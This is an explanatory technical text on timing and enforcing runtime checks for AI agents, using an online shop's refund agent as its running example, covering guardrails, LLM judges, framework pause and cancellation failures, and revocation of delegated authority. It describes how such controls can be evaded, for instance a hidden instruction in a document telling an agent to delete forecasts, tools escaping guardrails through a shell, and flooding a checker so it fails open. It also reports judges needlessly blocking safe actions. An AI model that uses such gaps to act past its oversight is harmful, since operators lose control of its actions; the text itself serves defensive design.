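A final check can stop a refund only if the refund waits for the result. A rule that takes a few milliseconds adds almost no delay, but a language model that reads the whole conversation may need a second or more, and a person may need an hour. For these slower checks, the team has to choose between a synchronous check, which the action waits for, and an asynchronous check, which runs while the action proceeds or after it.

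### Four ways to time a check

Suppose agent 12 proposes a $20 refund, and a check on it takes 1.2 seconds. The agent also has to write to the customer, which takes the model 3 seconds.

| Arrangement | Payment goes out after | Agent finishes after | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the answer | 1.2 seconds | 4.2 seconds | The customer gets no money |
| Check in parallel, but hold the payment | 1.2 seconds | 3 seconds | The customer gets no money, and the agent discards its message |
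| Act, and undo if the check fails | 0 seconds | 3 seconds | The shop tries to get the $20 back |
| Act, and review later | 0 seconds | 3 seconds | The shop learns of the mistake the next day |

Waiting is the safest choice unless the delay does harm. If a security agent needs approval to disconnect an infected machine, the infection may spread while a person considers the request.

In the parallel arrangement, the agent starts writing its message while the check runs, and the gate holds only the payment. This saves as much time as the check or the other work takes, whichever is shorter. If the agent needs the payment's confirmation number before it can write, it has nothing to do during the check, so the arrangement saves no time. The arrangement is unsafe when the work done during the check has effects outside the agent. For example, a search on an outside website can reveal a customer's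 address. If the shop displays the message as the model writes it, the customer may read that the money is on its way just before the check blocks the refund.

Acting first and undoing the action later, which engineers call compensation, sends the shop's payment 1.2 seconds earlier than holding it would, but the agent finishes no sooner. Acting first saves more time when the next step depends on the result. It also suits protective actions. For example, the security agent can disconnect the machine immediately, and a person can reconnect it if the alarm was false.

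A refund is harder to reverse because the shop has to charge the customer's card again, and the bank may decline. The refund agent probably has no permission to charge cards, so the shop needs a separate rule for reversals, and a program that carries them out even if the agent has stopped. Compensation is unsafe whenever somebody can use the result before the reversal, for example by spending the money, reading an email or running published code.

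A later review saves the same time and allows checks that are too slow to run during a task, but it can only prevent future mistakes. If an agent sends a wrong $5 voucher every ten minutes and nobody reads the log until the end of an eight-hour shift, the shop loses $240. Later review is best for actions that do little harm and for trying out a new check before the team relies on it.

### Guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

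Checks in the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, are called guardrails. An input guardrail examines the user's message, either before the agent starts or in parallel with it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the SDK's JavaScript version, gave parallel running as the default and warned that the agent may already have run tools by the time the check fails. Under this default, nothing holds the tools back during the check or reverses what they did if it fails.

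This can do harm if the agent acts before the check finishes. If the model takes 3 seconds to choose a refund and the guardrail takes 1.2 seconds, the check stops the agent in time. If the guardrail slows to 5 seconds on a busy afternoon, the refund may go out before the check fails. A team that tests only on quiet days won't see this. Release 0.8.0 of the Python version included a fix that cancels the model's work when a parallel check fails, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*. Cancelling that work doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone out.

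Setting the option runInParallel to false makes the agent wait for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and its examples set the option explicitly. It is safer for other teams to set it explicitly too, because a later release could change the default. OpenAI (2026) published seven releases of the Python version between September and November.

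An input guardrail checks the customer's message, not the refund the agent later proposes, even when the agent waits for the check to finish. It also runs only for the first agent in a chain, so if a reception agent passes the customer to a refund agent, the refund agent's own input guardrail doesn't run.

A tool guardrail closes much of this gap. It runs before every call to the tool it is attached to, and it can allow the call, reject it with an explanation or stop the run. OpenAI advises putting checks next to the tool that causes the side effect. But tool guardrails don't cover the SDK's hosted tools or its built-in shell tool, so an agent with a shell may still have another way to reach the payment service.

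A team could build the held arrangement from these parts. It would start the slow check when the customer's message arrives, let the agent look up the order in the meantime, and have the refund tool's guardrail wait for the verdict. The team would have to write its own code to connect the guardrail to the slow check.

When a person must review a tool call, the SDK records a pending approval instead of running the tool. The application can store the state of the run and resume it after the decision, even hours later. The run is paused until then, so the agent can't help the customer with anything else in that conversation. If the refund tool instead created a pending refund for another service to release, the agent could carry on.

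### A language model as the judge

Some checks take a second or more because a second language model acts as judge. Google offers this under the name semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026. An administrator writes the rules in plain English, and the judge applies them as written, without translating them into a formal language. Google Cloud's *Overview* describes the sequence, which for a refund would be:

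1. The agent's model proposes the refund in its response.
2. Google's Agent Gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent's software, and looks up the rules for this agent.
3. The gateway sends the proposed call to the policy engine, where the judge also gets the rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of available tools.
4. The judge decides whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it follows the rules.
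5. If the call passes both tests, the response reaches the agent unchanged. Otherwise, the engine replaces the call with a denial message.

The agent waits while the judge evaluates each action. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) repeats Google's example of a finance agent whose one rule restricts who may receive unreleased results. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some draft forecasts. No rule forbids the deletion, but the judge denies it because the user never asked for it.

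The test of intent would do less for the refund desk. It protects a user from instructions that someone else has planted, but at the desk the user is the customer, who may be making a false claim. When a dishonest customer asks for a refund and the agent proposes one, the proposal matches the request, so the shop would have to depend on its written rules.

Google's refund rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, and the judge applies it to an $89 order. An ordinary gate can compare those two numbers faster than the judge can, with no risk of misreading them. A judge is more useful for a rule such as "don't refund the express charge if the customer says the parcel came on time", because applying it requires reading the conversation.

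The judge can use only the information in its input. It can't enforce the daily cap, for instance, because the conversation doesn't contain the day's total. Google advises administrators to put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions. Administrators then have another copy to keep current. If the instructions still mention a $500 limit after noon, the judge's input will contain two conflicting limits.

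Some calls never reach the judge. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* lists the web paths of the model services that the gateway should watch. If the shop adds a model from another provider but forgets to add its path, the log will show no verdicts for that model's calls. The engine also doesn't support streaming, which displays text as the model writes it, so customers have to wait for each complete response as well as for the judge.

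Google gives no figure for the judge's delay, though customers can trace it for each request. In Google's sample log, one refund check used 1,859 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. If every check used that many, the judge would process about 124,000 tokens a second at the refund desk's 67 checks a second. Judging only the refunds, at 300 a day, would take about 560,000 tokens a day. To limit the judge to refunds, the shop could attach its rules to the refund tool alone and switch off the test of intent. But this would switch off the test for every request on the same connection, and that test is the part that fixed rules can't replace.

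### Whether a judge belongs in the decision

Microsoft gives speed as one reason for keeping language models out of its toolkit's final decision. It puts its own rule checks at under a millisecond and guards based on language models at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Its stronger argument is that decisions must be reproducible. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec acknowledges that the verdicts of Google's judge may vary, and recommends a dry run first, in which the engine logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. Microsoft would leave the interpretation of text to the people who draft the rules or review what a trial run would have blocked.

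The reply is that a permission describes what an agent is allowed to do but can't show whether anyone wanted it done. The finance agent is allowed to delete drafts whether the instruction comes from its user or from text hidden in a document. Microsoft's arrangement would catch an unwanted deletion only if someone had foreseen it and written a rule for it.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a checker on 500 actions. One used handwritten rules to classify each action, and the other used GPT-4o. In both, fixed logic then made the decision. The GPT-4o version blocked 43% of the attacks, compared with 29% for the rules version, but it also blocked 17% of the harmless actions, compared with 4%. Its average check took 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.09 milliseconds for the rules version.

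The shop can keep its fixed limits and still get some of the benefit if the judge is allowed to refuse a refund or refer it to a person, but never to approve one that a rule forbids. Google recommends something similar, since its policies add to ordinary access control and don't override it. An inconsistent judge might still block a valid refund or miss a false claim, but nothing said in a conversation could make it raise the $50 limit.

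### Cheap checks first

Chen and colleagues' system, OpenAgentFlow, starts with the checks that need the least computation. The first stage applies fixed rules about which agent may do what. It can decide on the action itself or mark it for mandatory review. The second stage compares the action's contents with sensitive values seen earlier in the session. If one agent looks up a phone number and another puts it in an email, this stage can block the email. A small language model judges the remaining actions, and a larger one decides any that are still unclear. The small model can refuse an action marked for review but can't approve it.

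At the refund desk, the first stage would compare the amount with $50. The second would check that the money is going back to the card used for the order. A judge would read the conversation only in cases such as a customer's request to send the money to a different account.

On 300 constructed cases, the two rule stages alone decided 280 correctly, compared with 282 for the full system. The rule stages made 99% of their decisions in less than half a millisecond. Most of the cases suited the rules because they involved known kinds of data moving to places where it shouldn't go. The rules missed all ten leaks of disguised data and blocked all ten harmless values, such as order numbers, that resembled private data. In a separate test, they caught none of 50 leaks in which the system hadn't recorded where the data came from.

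The second main test used 1,220 actions from a public benchmark, of which 352 were unsafe. Here the rules mostly decided which actions needed review, and the small model did the sorting. It settled 718 actions, all but six of them safe. The other 502 went to the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B. Chen and colleagues also had the larger model judge all 1,220 actions by itself:

| | Staged path | Larger model alone |
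|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 97.6% | 91.5% |
| Unsafe actions let through | 12 of 352 | 5 of 352 |
| Safe actions blocked | 17 of 868 | 99 of 868 |

The staged path let through seven more unsafe actions and blocked 82 fewer safe ones, so it is the better choice unless an unsafe action does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That threshold depends on how common unsafe actions are, and they made up 29% of this benchmark. If only 1% of the shop's refunds are bad and the error rates stay the same, the threshold rises to about 470 times.

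The share of safe actions blocked also depends heavily on the final judge. Of the 156 safe actions that reached the last stage, Qwen blocked 11%, Gemini 3 Flash 46% and GPT-4o 60%. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the models took on this benchmark. If the last stage took 1.2 seconds, sending it 41% of the actions would reduce the average time per action to about half a second, plus the small model's time.

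### What waiting is worth

Whether an agent should wait comes down to two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the action is bad, *c* the share of bad actions that the check catches, and *L* the loss that nobody can undo afterwards. The agent should wait if:

cost of the delay < *p* × *c* × *L*

Compare a $20 refund with an email that contains a customer's case file. The table assumes that the check catches 97% of bad actions, about what the staged path achieved. The other inputs are invented:

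| | $20 refund | Email with a case file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is bad | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss that nobody can undo | $20 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss that waiting avoids | 19 cents | $1.94 |
| Cost of an hour's delay | 5 cents | 50 cents |

Both the refund and the email should wait for their checks, even for an hour. Holding a valid refund that long means the customer gets $20 slightly late, and card refunds often take days anyway, though thirty held refunds would tie up $600 of the daily cap. If an email goes to the wrong person, asking them to delete it doesn't undo what they have read, so waiting is worth ten times as much for the email, even though bad emails are ten times rarer.

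Refusing valid refunds can cost more than the delay. Suppose each needless refusal takes $3 of staff time to sort out, and the error rates from the benchmark apply to the shop. Needless refusals would then cost about 6 cents per refund on the staged path and about 34 cents with the larger model alone. The larger model would prevent only about 20 cents of losses per refund, so using it on every $20 refund would lose money.

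Human review has to be selective for the same reason. If a review costs $1 of staff time, checking 1,000 refunds costs $1,000 to prevent at most $200 in losses. If cheap rules pick out 50 suspicious refunds that include eight of the ten bad ones, the reviews cost $50 and prevent up to $160 in losses.

Some actions aren't worth delaying for a check. If a wrong delivery date does 5 cents of harm and 1% of lookups are bad, each check saves a twentieth of a cent. Over 50 lookups, a 1.2-second judge would add a minute to the task, so reviewing a sample later is enough. For the infected machine, *L* is small because a person can reconnect it, but delay may do a lot of harm, so the agent should act first.

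The chance of a bad action, *p*, also depends on whether the check comes before or after the action. If the shop paid every refund under $20 before checking it, dishonest customers would soon learn to claim $19. The shop should recalculate *p* from its own records and set a separate daily cap, perhaps $200, on refunds it pays before checking them.

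## Stopping work that has already started

Suppose a batch of kettles arrives cracked, and at 11:58 agent 12 sends the payment service 40 refunds of $80 each. Gate 3 allows all of them under the $500 limit. The payment service queues them and pays one every six seconds, so it has paid 20 by noon. The manager then cuts the limit to $50, and gate 3 receives the change at once. But the other 20 refunds have already passed the gate, so the payment service pays out another $1,600 over the next two minutes.

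Whether this is a mistake depends on why the manager cut the limit. The shop may want to honour the old limit if it has promised these customers their money, but if someone is misusing agent 12, all 20 refunds may be losses. The manager should therefore state whether a change also covers work the shop has already accepted.

A queue is only one of the places where an old permission can survive:

| What carries the old permission | Example | Why the new rule at the gate may miss it |
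|---|---|---|
| A queued job | 20 refunds waiting at the payment service | They have already passed the gate |
| A parallel branch | An email that goes out while the manager considers a refund | The pause may cover only the refund |
| A derived credential | A token that agent 12 made for a helper | It may stay valid after the shop revokes agent 12's own token |
| A scheduled task | A job that retries failed refunds at 18:00 | It may run under its own account |
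| Another agent | A helper working through ten orders for agent 12 | It runs separately and may use another gate |

### What a stop should guarantee

Toolkits for building agents let an operator pause a run for approval, reject an action, resume the run or cancel it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four guarantees that an operator would expect from these controls:

- **Pause:** none of the run's controlled actions takes effect before the decision.
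- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** each action takes effect at most once.
- **Cancellation or time-out:** once the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further action from it takes effect.

The guarantees apply at the commit point. A program may keep computing after a cancellation, as long as it can't change anything outside.

Vendors don't set out all of these guarantees in a formal specification. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as LangGraph's description of pausing "graph execution" to wait for input. A framework that breaks a guarantee may be working as its developers intended, but an operator who clicks "reject" can still be wrong about what happened.

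### Six frameworks tested without a model

Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no language model, so the results depended only on how each framework runs its work. Each program wrote to a log when an action took effect, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | A finished action ran again after resumption | An action took effect after cancellation |
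|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes |

In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause failed when two actions belonged to the same step and the framework paused only one. Suppose agent 12 proposes an $80 refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the email before the manager decides, so the customer expects the money even if the manager then rejects the refund.

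A faster decision wouldn't help, because in every failure the second action finished during the step that triggered the pause, before any program could relay a rejection.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run during the pause. All 577 actions that were on other branches but in the same step as the approval request ran. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval ran, and neither did any of the 331 actions on other branches that were due in later steps. A designer can therefore protect a sensitive action by placing it after the approval. This is harder when a model can propose several tool calls at once, because the model then determines which calls share a step.

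Repeated actions have a different cause. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step pays a refund and then pauses for approval of another action, the customer gets the refund twice. The three frameworks that avoided this keep a record of finished work.

Whether cancellation stops a tool often depends on how the developer wrote it. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread kept running, and its action took effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation. When Khan wrote the tool as an asynchronous function, which Python can interrupt, it stopped cleanly in all three frameworks tested. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running.

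The frameworks also handle time limits differently. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the action went through. OpenAI's toolkit doesn't let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool it can't interrupt. This is less convenient but safer, because the developer learns of the problem before any customer is affected.

Temporal is a system that records the progress of long jobs so that they can survive a crash. In Khan's tests, it prevented the repeated action, but another action still ran during the wait for approval. This result is consistent with Temporal's documentation.

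### Live models and reported incidents

Khan next connected four models to LangGraph and gave each 300 runs on three tasks that were likely to expose the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%:

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

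Whenever a model proposed the sensitive action alongside other calls, the action ran during the pause. The differences between the models therefore come from how often each one groups the action with other calls, and a team could start to see the failure after changing only its model.

The 18% is not an estimate for ordinary work. When Khan examined two models on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, neither combined a change with a lookup in any of the 71 batches of calls that included a change. However, 9 of GPT-4o's 52 such batches contained two or more changes. These are older models, so rates for current ones may differ.

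Khan also found 13 public reports from users of three of the frameworks. Six described repeated work after resumption and two described failed cancellations. The other five concerned approvals in parallel branches, but none described an action taking effect while someone was deciding. The absence of such reports is weak evidence that the pause failure is rare, because an operator may never notice it.

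### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. The tool sends an identifier for the run, a name for the action and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
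4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides. Otherwise, release it.

The framework can still start the email at the wrong moment, but the email tool can't send it without SoundGate's permission. The shop has to mark both the refund and the email as needing approval, because SoundGate has no record that one depends on the other. Meanwhile, the agent can still look up orders.

When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause. Khan also tested SoundGate's effect on valid work with 20 τ-bench tasks, approving every change automatically. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent made and added a median of 1.1 ms to each, in tasks that typically took more than 30 seconds. Twenty changes are too few to rule out an occasional wrongful refusal. In a separate load test, a version that saves its decisions to disk before responding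 had a median delay of about 7–11 ms.

SoundGate's protection against duplicates depends on the action's name. If the shop names the action with "refund" and the order number, a repeated request has the same name and SoundGate refuses it. With this name, SoundGate would also refuse a valid second partial refund on the same order. If the framework generates a new name for each attempt, the customer can still receive the money twice.

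SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. If it releases the batch of 40 refunds as one action at 11:58, cancelling the run at noon won't stop any of them. To allow that, the payment service would have to check with SoundGate again just before paying each refund. SoundGate could then refuse the last 20, and the extra checks would take about 44 ms in total.

Like any gate, SoundGate can only check actions that pass through it. In tests, Khan prevented tools from bypassing it by having the operating system block their network connections to anything except SoundGate. A tool that a developer had forgotten to connect to SoundGate then failed with an error instead of acting unchecked.

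### Showing that old work has stopped

A batch may pass through several systems, and the shop needs to know when none of them can still act on the old permission. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, examines this problem. A reply to a cancellation request shows only that a system received the request. Ending agent 12's process stops only that program, and revoking its token disables only that token. The 20 refunds can remain in the queue after all three steps.

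Zhu and Wang call their goal root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority from which other permissions derive, such as the shop's permission for agent 12 to issue refunds. Quiescence means that this grant can no longer cause any new action, although other work may continue.

Suppose that at noon the manager also withdraws agent 12's permission, because someone has been misusing the agent. The method would deal with the batch like this:

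1. **Retire the old authority.** A central ledger marks the permission as retired at 12:00:00. It also fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages already sent under that permission. Nobody can now create new tokens or tasks under it, but the queued refunds can still go out.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** The shop finds the 20 queued refunds, the helper's token and the retry job due at 18:00.
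3. **Install a barrier at each provider.** At 12:00:30 the payment service starts to refuse refunds under the retired permission. By then it has paid five more, for $400. It issues a signed receipt for each of the five, showing that it accepted the refund before the barrier.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between systems has its own number. The shop matches each number with a record that the receiver accepted the message, refused it at the barrier or let it expire.
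5. **Return a verdict.** The answer is "stopped" if the evidence is complete and shows no remaining work. It is "not stopped" if the evidence shows work that can still act, and "unknown" if evidence is missing or contradictory.

Steps 1 and 3 happen at different times because the ledger can't change every provider at once. Even with a perfect record of the withdrawal, the shop pays five refunds before the barrier is in place. An operator who sees "unknown" has to keep investigating or isolate that system, because the method never changes "unknown" to "stopped" after a time-out.

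### Why two empty queues aren't enough

Checking whether each system's queue is empty would be simpler, but it can miss a request in transit between systems. Suppose the shop's retry service sends a refund to the payment service at 12:00:20, and it arrives at 12:00:22. At 12:00:21 both services would correctly report empty queues, even though the work had not stopped.

Counting messages doesn't solve the problem either. If the retry service has sent ten refunds and the payment service has received ten messages, one of them a duplicate, the totals match but one refund is still on its way. Numbering the messages shows which one is missing.

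The payment service's barrier should refuse a refund that arrives after 12:00:30, but the shop can't claim that all the old work has stopped until a record shows what happened to that refund.

### Work with a second valid authority

Stopping everything agent 12 has worked on would also block valid work. Suppose five of the 15 refunds still in the queue are for kettles under a safety recall, and a director has approved $80 refunds for these kettles as an exception to the new limit. The same payment worker handles all 15 refunds.

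If the shop shuts down the worker, five customers don't get money they are due, but if the worker carries on, it could use its valid recall approval to justify the other ten refunds. The payment service therefore has to consider each refund separately. It may move a refund to the recall approval only if that approval is current, is sufficient by itself and covers exactly the same payment. It makes the switch in a single step and keeps a receipt.

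The five recall refunds, totaling $400, then go out, and the barrier stops the other ten, saving $800. If the recall refunds had needed both agent 12's permission and the director's approval, losing either one would have stopped them too.

### The evidence for root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 scripted cases, and all had the expected outcome. Seven of the cases show what the barrier adds:

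| What the controller did | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Went through in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 | Went through |
| Did both and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Did the same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Did the same while another process had an outdated copy | 1 | Refused |

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation, even though they had recalculated the hashes to match.

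These small tests ran on a local program, with harmless records in place of payments and no real agent framework, cloud service or payment provider. Zhu and Wang also prove that the method never wrongly returns "stopped" if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the list of systems is complete, so a forgotten retry job could make that answer wrong.

Each provider must also be able to install a barrier or show in another way that no old work remains. If an outside payment company can do neither, the verdict for that company's part is always "unknown". The shop could queue refunds itself and send them to the company one at a time, which would leave at most one refund beyond the shop's control.

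Even "stopped" doesn't mean that the shop has recovered any money. The five refunds paid between noon and the barrier remain paid.

### Revocation along a delegation chain

Agent 12 may have given part of its authority to a helper agent, which may have given part of that to a third. The problem of revoking authority along such chains is "largely unsolved", according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, a standards group.

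How hard it is to revoke an agent's permissions depends on how agents pass them on. If each agent requests a narrower token from a central server, the server can record which agent received each token and revoke it, but every delegation has to wait for the server. An agent can narrow a macaroon or similar token by itself, so the issuer may have no record that an agent further down the chain holds one, and there is no obvious way to withdraw it.

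One remedy is to make each agent's credential depend on regular signals that the agent above it is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design in which a credential stops working once its parent stops sending these signals. The delay before the credential stops working is called the zombie window. If each signal is valid for 30 seconds, the helper can continue for up to 30 seconds after the shop shuts down agent 12. The third agent might have up to 60 seconds if it relies only on the helper's signals.

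The shop may want to act before it is sure that agent 12 is compromised. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the authority it can currently use. The shop could immediately restrict agent 12 to looking up orders, then restore its refund permission if the suspicion proves false.

Chains can also join, for example when the helper works for both agent 12 and a returns agent, and each has authorized it to issue refunds. According to *VERA* (2026), most existing mechanisms don't define what should happen when an administrator revokes only one of these links. As Zhou and Zhang explain in their survey, VERA lets the helper keep its access as long as one independent path remains. This rule determines whether the helper may keep working, but any refunds it has already queued for agent 12 still need a barrier.

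### Revocation notices and short-lived tokens

A gate can keep accepting a signed token until it expires, so the service that revokes a token has to send the gates a message. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), defines such messages for "human or robotic users". According to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, the foundation approved CAEP together with the Shared Signals Framework, which delivers the messages.

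At the refund desk, the identity service could send the payment service a "session revoked" message about agent 12. Other messages are for changed credentials or out-of-date token contents, such as a role. None of the eight message types identifies a queued job or delegated task. The payment service would therefore need its own record linking agent 12's session to the 20 refunds, and its own rule for stopping them.

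A message can also include the time of the revocation, which may be earlier than the time of the message. In one of the standard's examples, the gap is 168 seconds. At one refund every six seconds, the payment service could pay 28 refunds in that gap. With both times, the service can at least identify the refunds it paid after the revocation and pass them to a person.

Two products that support CAEP may not support the same messages. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for messages about revoked sessions, changed credentials and the security status of devices, but a product doesn't have to support all three. The profile doesn't cover messages about changes to a token's contents. A shop that wants to use such a message to lower an agent's limit should test it first, or end the session and issue a new token.

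South recommends use limits in case a revocation arrives late, but neither these limits nor short token lifetimes are enough to stop refunds that are already queued. South also notes that long tasks can outlast their tokens and need new ones. If software renews tokens automatically without checking whether the task is still allowed, a five-minute lifetime won't stop a task that runs all night.

Revoking agent 12's session also leaves its account in place, so the agent may be able to sign in again. South distinguishes revoking a session from removing an agent's identity, which includes deleting the agent from every access list and dealing with whatever it owns. Agent 12 owns the retry job due at 18:00. The shop should delete that job or assign it to a new owner under a current permission. Otherwise, the job may start paying refunds six hours after the manager stopped the agent.

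## Planning for outages and testing the system

A rule change or revocation reaches a gate only if the network works. When a gate loses contact with the authority, it must either stop or continue with rules that may be out of date.

Suppose gate 7 loses contact at 11:55, and at 12:01 an agent asks it to refund the $80 kettle. The manager may have cut the limit at noon or left it at $500. Gate 7 has received no message in either case, so it has to act the same way in both. If it pays, it may break the new limit. If it refuses, it may deny a customer a refund they are due. If it waits for the connection to return, the customer gets no answer until then.

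### The CAP theorem applied to permissions

The same reasoning proves the CAP theorem, a well-known result about networked systems. The letters stand for three properties:

- Consistency: every answer is as correct as if a single server had handled all the requests in order.
- Availability: every request eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance: the service keeps its guarantees even when a network failure splits the servers into groups that can't communicate.

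*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) shows that a service that stores a changing value can't guarantee both consistency and availability if its network can lose messages. At the refund desk, that value is the limit. A gate could answer "deny" to every request, but customers with valid refunds would experience this as an outage.

A slow network causes the same problem, because a late message looks like a lost one until it arrives. In a 2012 InfoQ article, Eric Brewer, who proposed the theorem, writes that when a request times out, the program must either cancel the operation or go ahead and risk inconsistency. Retrying only postpones this decision. With a shorter time-out, the gate treats more slow replies as outages.

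Brewer calls it misleading to summarise the CAP theorem as a choice of two properties out of three, as people often do, because partitions are rare and the choice can differ from one operation to the next. On an ordinary day, the shop can have both current rules and quick answers. It only has to decide in advance what should happen to each kind of action when contact fails.

### Stopping, continuing, or continuing for a while

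During an outage, a gate that fails closed blocks the action, and a gate that fails open allows it. A compromise is to set a maximum rule age. The gate keeps applying its own copy of the rules until the copy reaches that age, then fails closed. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of content that may be an hour out of date but not a day.

The acceptable age can also change with the situation. In another of their examples, an airline can sell seats from old data while the plane is nearly empty, but needs fresher data as it fills up. Similarly, a minute-old total for the daily cap may be safe to use when $8,000 of the cap is left, but not when only $500 is left.

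Brewer recommends going through every combination of operation and rule to decide whether to allow, delay or change the operation during a partition. For the refund desk, the result might be:

| Action | When the gate can't reach the authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Save it as pending and check it again later | The shop may not get the money back |
| Look up a delivery date | Continue on rules up to ten minutes old | A wrong answer does little harm |
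| Read a case file with bank details | Stop | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Pause an agent | Allow | A person can reverse a mistaken pause |
| Restart a paused agent | Stop | Someone may have paused it because of misuse |

Saving a refund as pending does little harm, since the customer only has to know that the money is on its way. When the connection returns, the centre checks each saved refund against the current rules. If an agent requested $80 at 11:58 and gate 7 reconnects at 12:40, the $50 limit applies, unless the shop has decided to honour earlier requests.

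Cash machines take more risk. According to Brewer, a machine that has lost contact with the bank still pays out, but only up to perhaps $200. If the customer overdraws, the bank charges a fee and expects repayment. The shop could copy this by letting each gate keep paying refunds from its own small share of the daily cap, which would limit the total however long the outage lasted. Holding refunds is safer, though, because the shop may not be able to recover the money later as a bank can.

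A gate should be able to pause an agent without permission from the centre, although it still has to verify who is asking. An order to pause may not reach a gate that has lost contact. In that case, the maximum rule age still makes the gate stop the agent's lookups within ten minutes.

In Open Policy Agent, a team can write the age limit into the rule itself:

```
    time.now_ns() - data.issued_ns <= 600000000000
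```

This condition compares the gate's clock with a time stored in the bundle, in nanoseconds, and fails when that time is more than ten minutes old. The centre has to publish a bundle with a new time every minute, even if no rule has changed. The condition also blocks yesterday's bundle, even though its signature is still valid. But if the gate's clock is five minutes slow, the limit becomes 15 minutes.

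### Two defaults that differ

Kubernetes can send a change to an outside service, called an admission webhook, for approval before the change takes effect. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, Kubernetes waits 10 seconds by default and rejects the change if it gets an error or no answer. An administrator can set the wait to between 1 and 30 seconds, and can choose the "Ignore" setting to let the change through when the webhook fails.

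Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, has the opposite default. An organization can connect an outside threat-detection service that receives each proposed tool call and returns "allow" or "block". Microsoft says in prerelease documentation that the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second. Administrators can change the setting so that an error or a late answer blocks the request.

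Both defaults are reasonable, because a change to a company's servers can usually wait, while a person may be waiting for a chat agent that already has built-in protections. But one second is short for a check that uses a language model. The GPT-4o checker that Chen and colleagues tested took 1.2 seconds on average, so with a one-second limit many of its verdicts would arrive after the tool had started. Users can't tell a check that always times out from one that approves everything, so a team that fails open has to count the time-outs. An attacker may also flood the checking service to cause time-outs, which is a reason for checks against deliberate misuse to fail closed.

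Failing closed can block repairs. If the webhook has crashed and restarting it requires its own approval, the restart fails too. Kubernetes gives an example of an exemption in which requests from users with a special "breakglass" permission skip the webhook. He and Yu also allow emergency access, but they keep the emergency accounts away from agents and require separate authentication and audit.

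### What 99.9% availability means

A central engine that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of a 30-day month:

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

If the payment service has the same availability as the engine and the two fail independently, refunds, which need both, are unavailable for about 86 minutes a month. At 300 refunds a day, spread evenly, the engine's 43 minutes of downtime delay about nine refunds. If the agents work round the clock and make 67 checks a second, the same downtime leaves about 174,000 checks unanswered. Nearly all of these are for lookups and other small actions, which gain the most from a maximum rule age.

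How much a ten-minute limit helps depends on the length of each outage. If the centre publishes every minute and the gates poll every minute, a copy may be nearly two minutes old when contact fails. The gate can then continue for another eight to ten minutes:

| How the 43.2 minutes fall | Time for which lookups stop |
|---|---|
| One outage | 33–35 minutes |
| Four outages of 10.8 minutes | 3–11 minutes in total |
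| Twelve outages of 3.6 minutes | None |

A team should therefore ask a supplier for the length of past outages as well as the percentage. A longer age limit would cover more outages, but a gate that missed a revocation would keep applying the old rule for longer.

Brewer notes that after an outage the two sides have to reconcile their records and make up for any mistakes. Each gate should keep a list of what it allowed while it was cut off. The centre can check that list against the rules in force at the time and pass any violations to a person. Each saved refund also needs a fixed request number so that it isn't paid twice.

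### Refusals and faults need different messages

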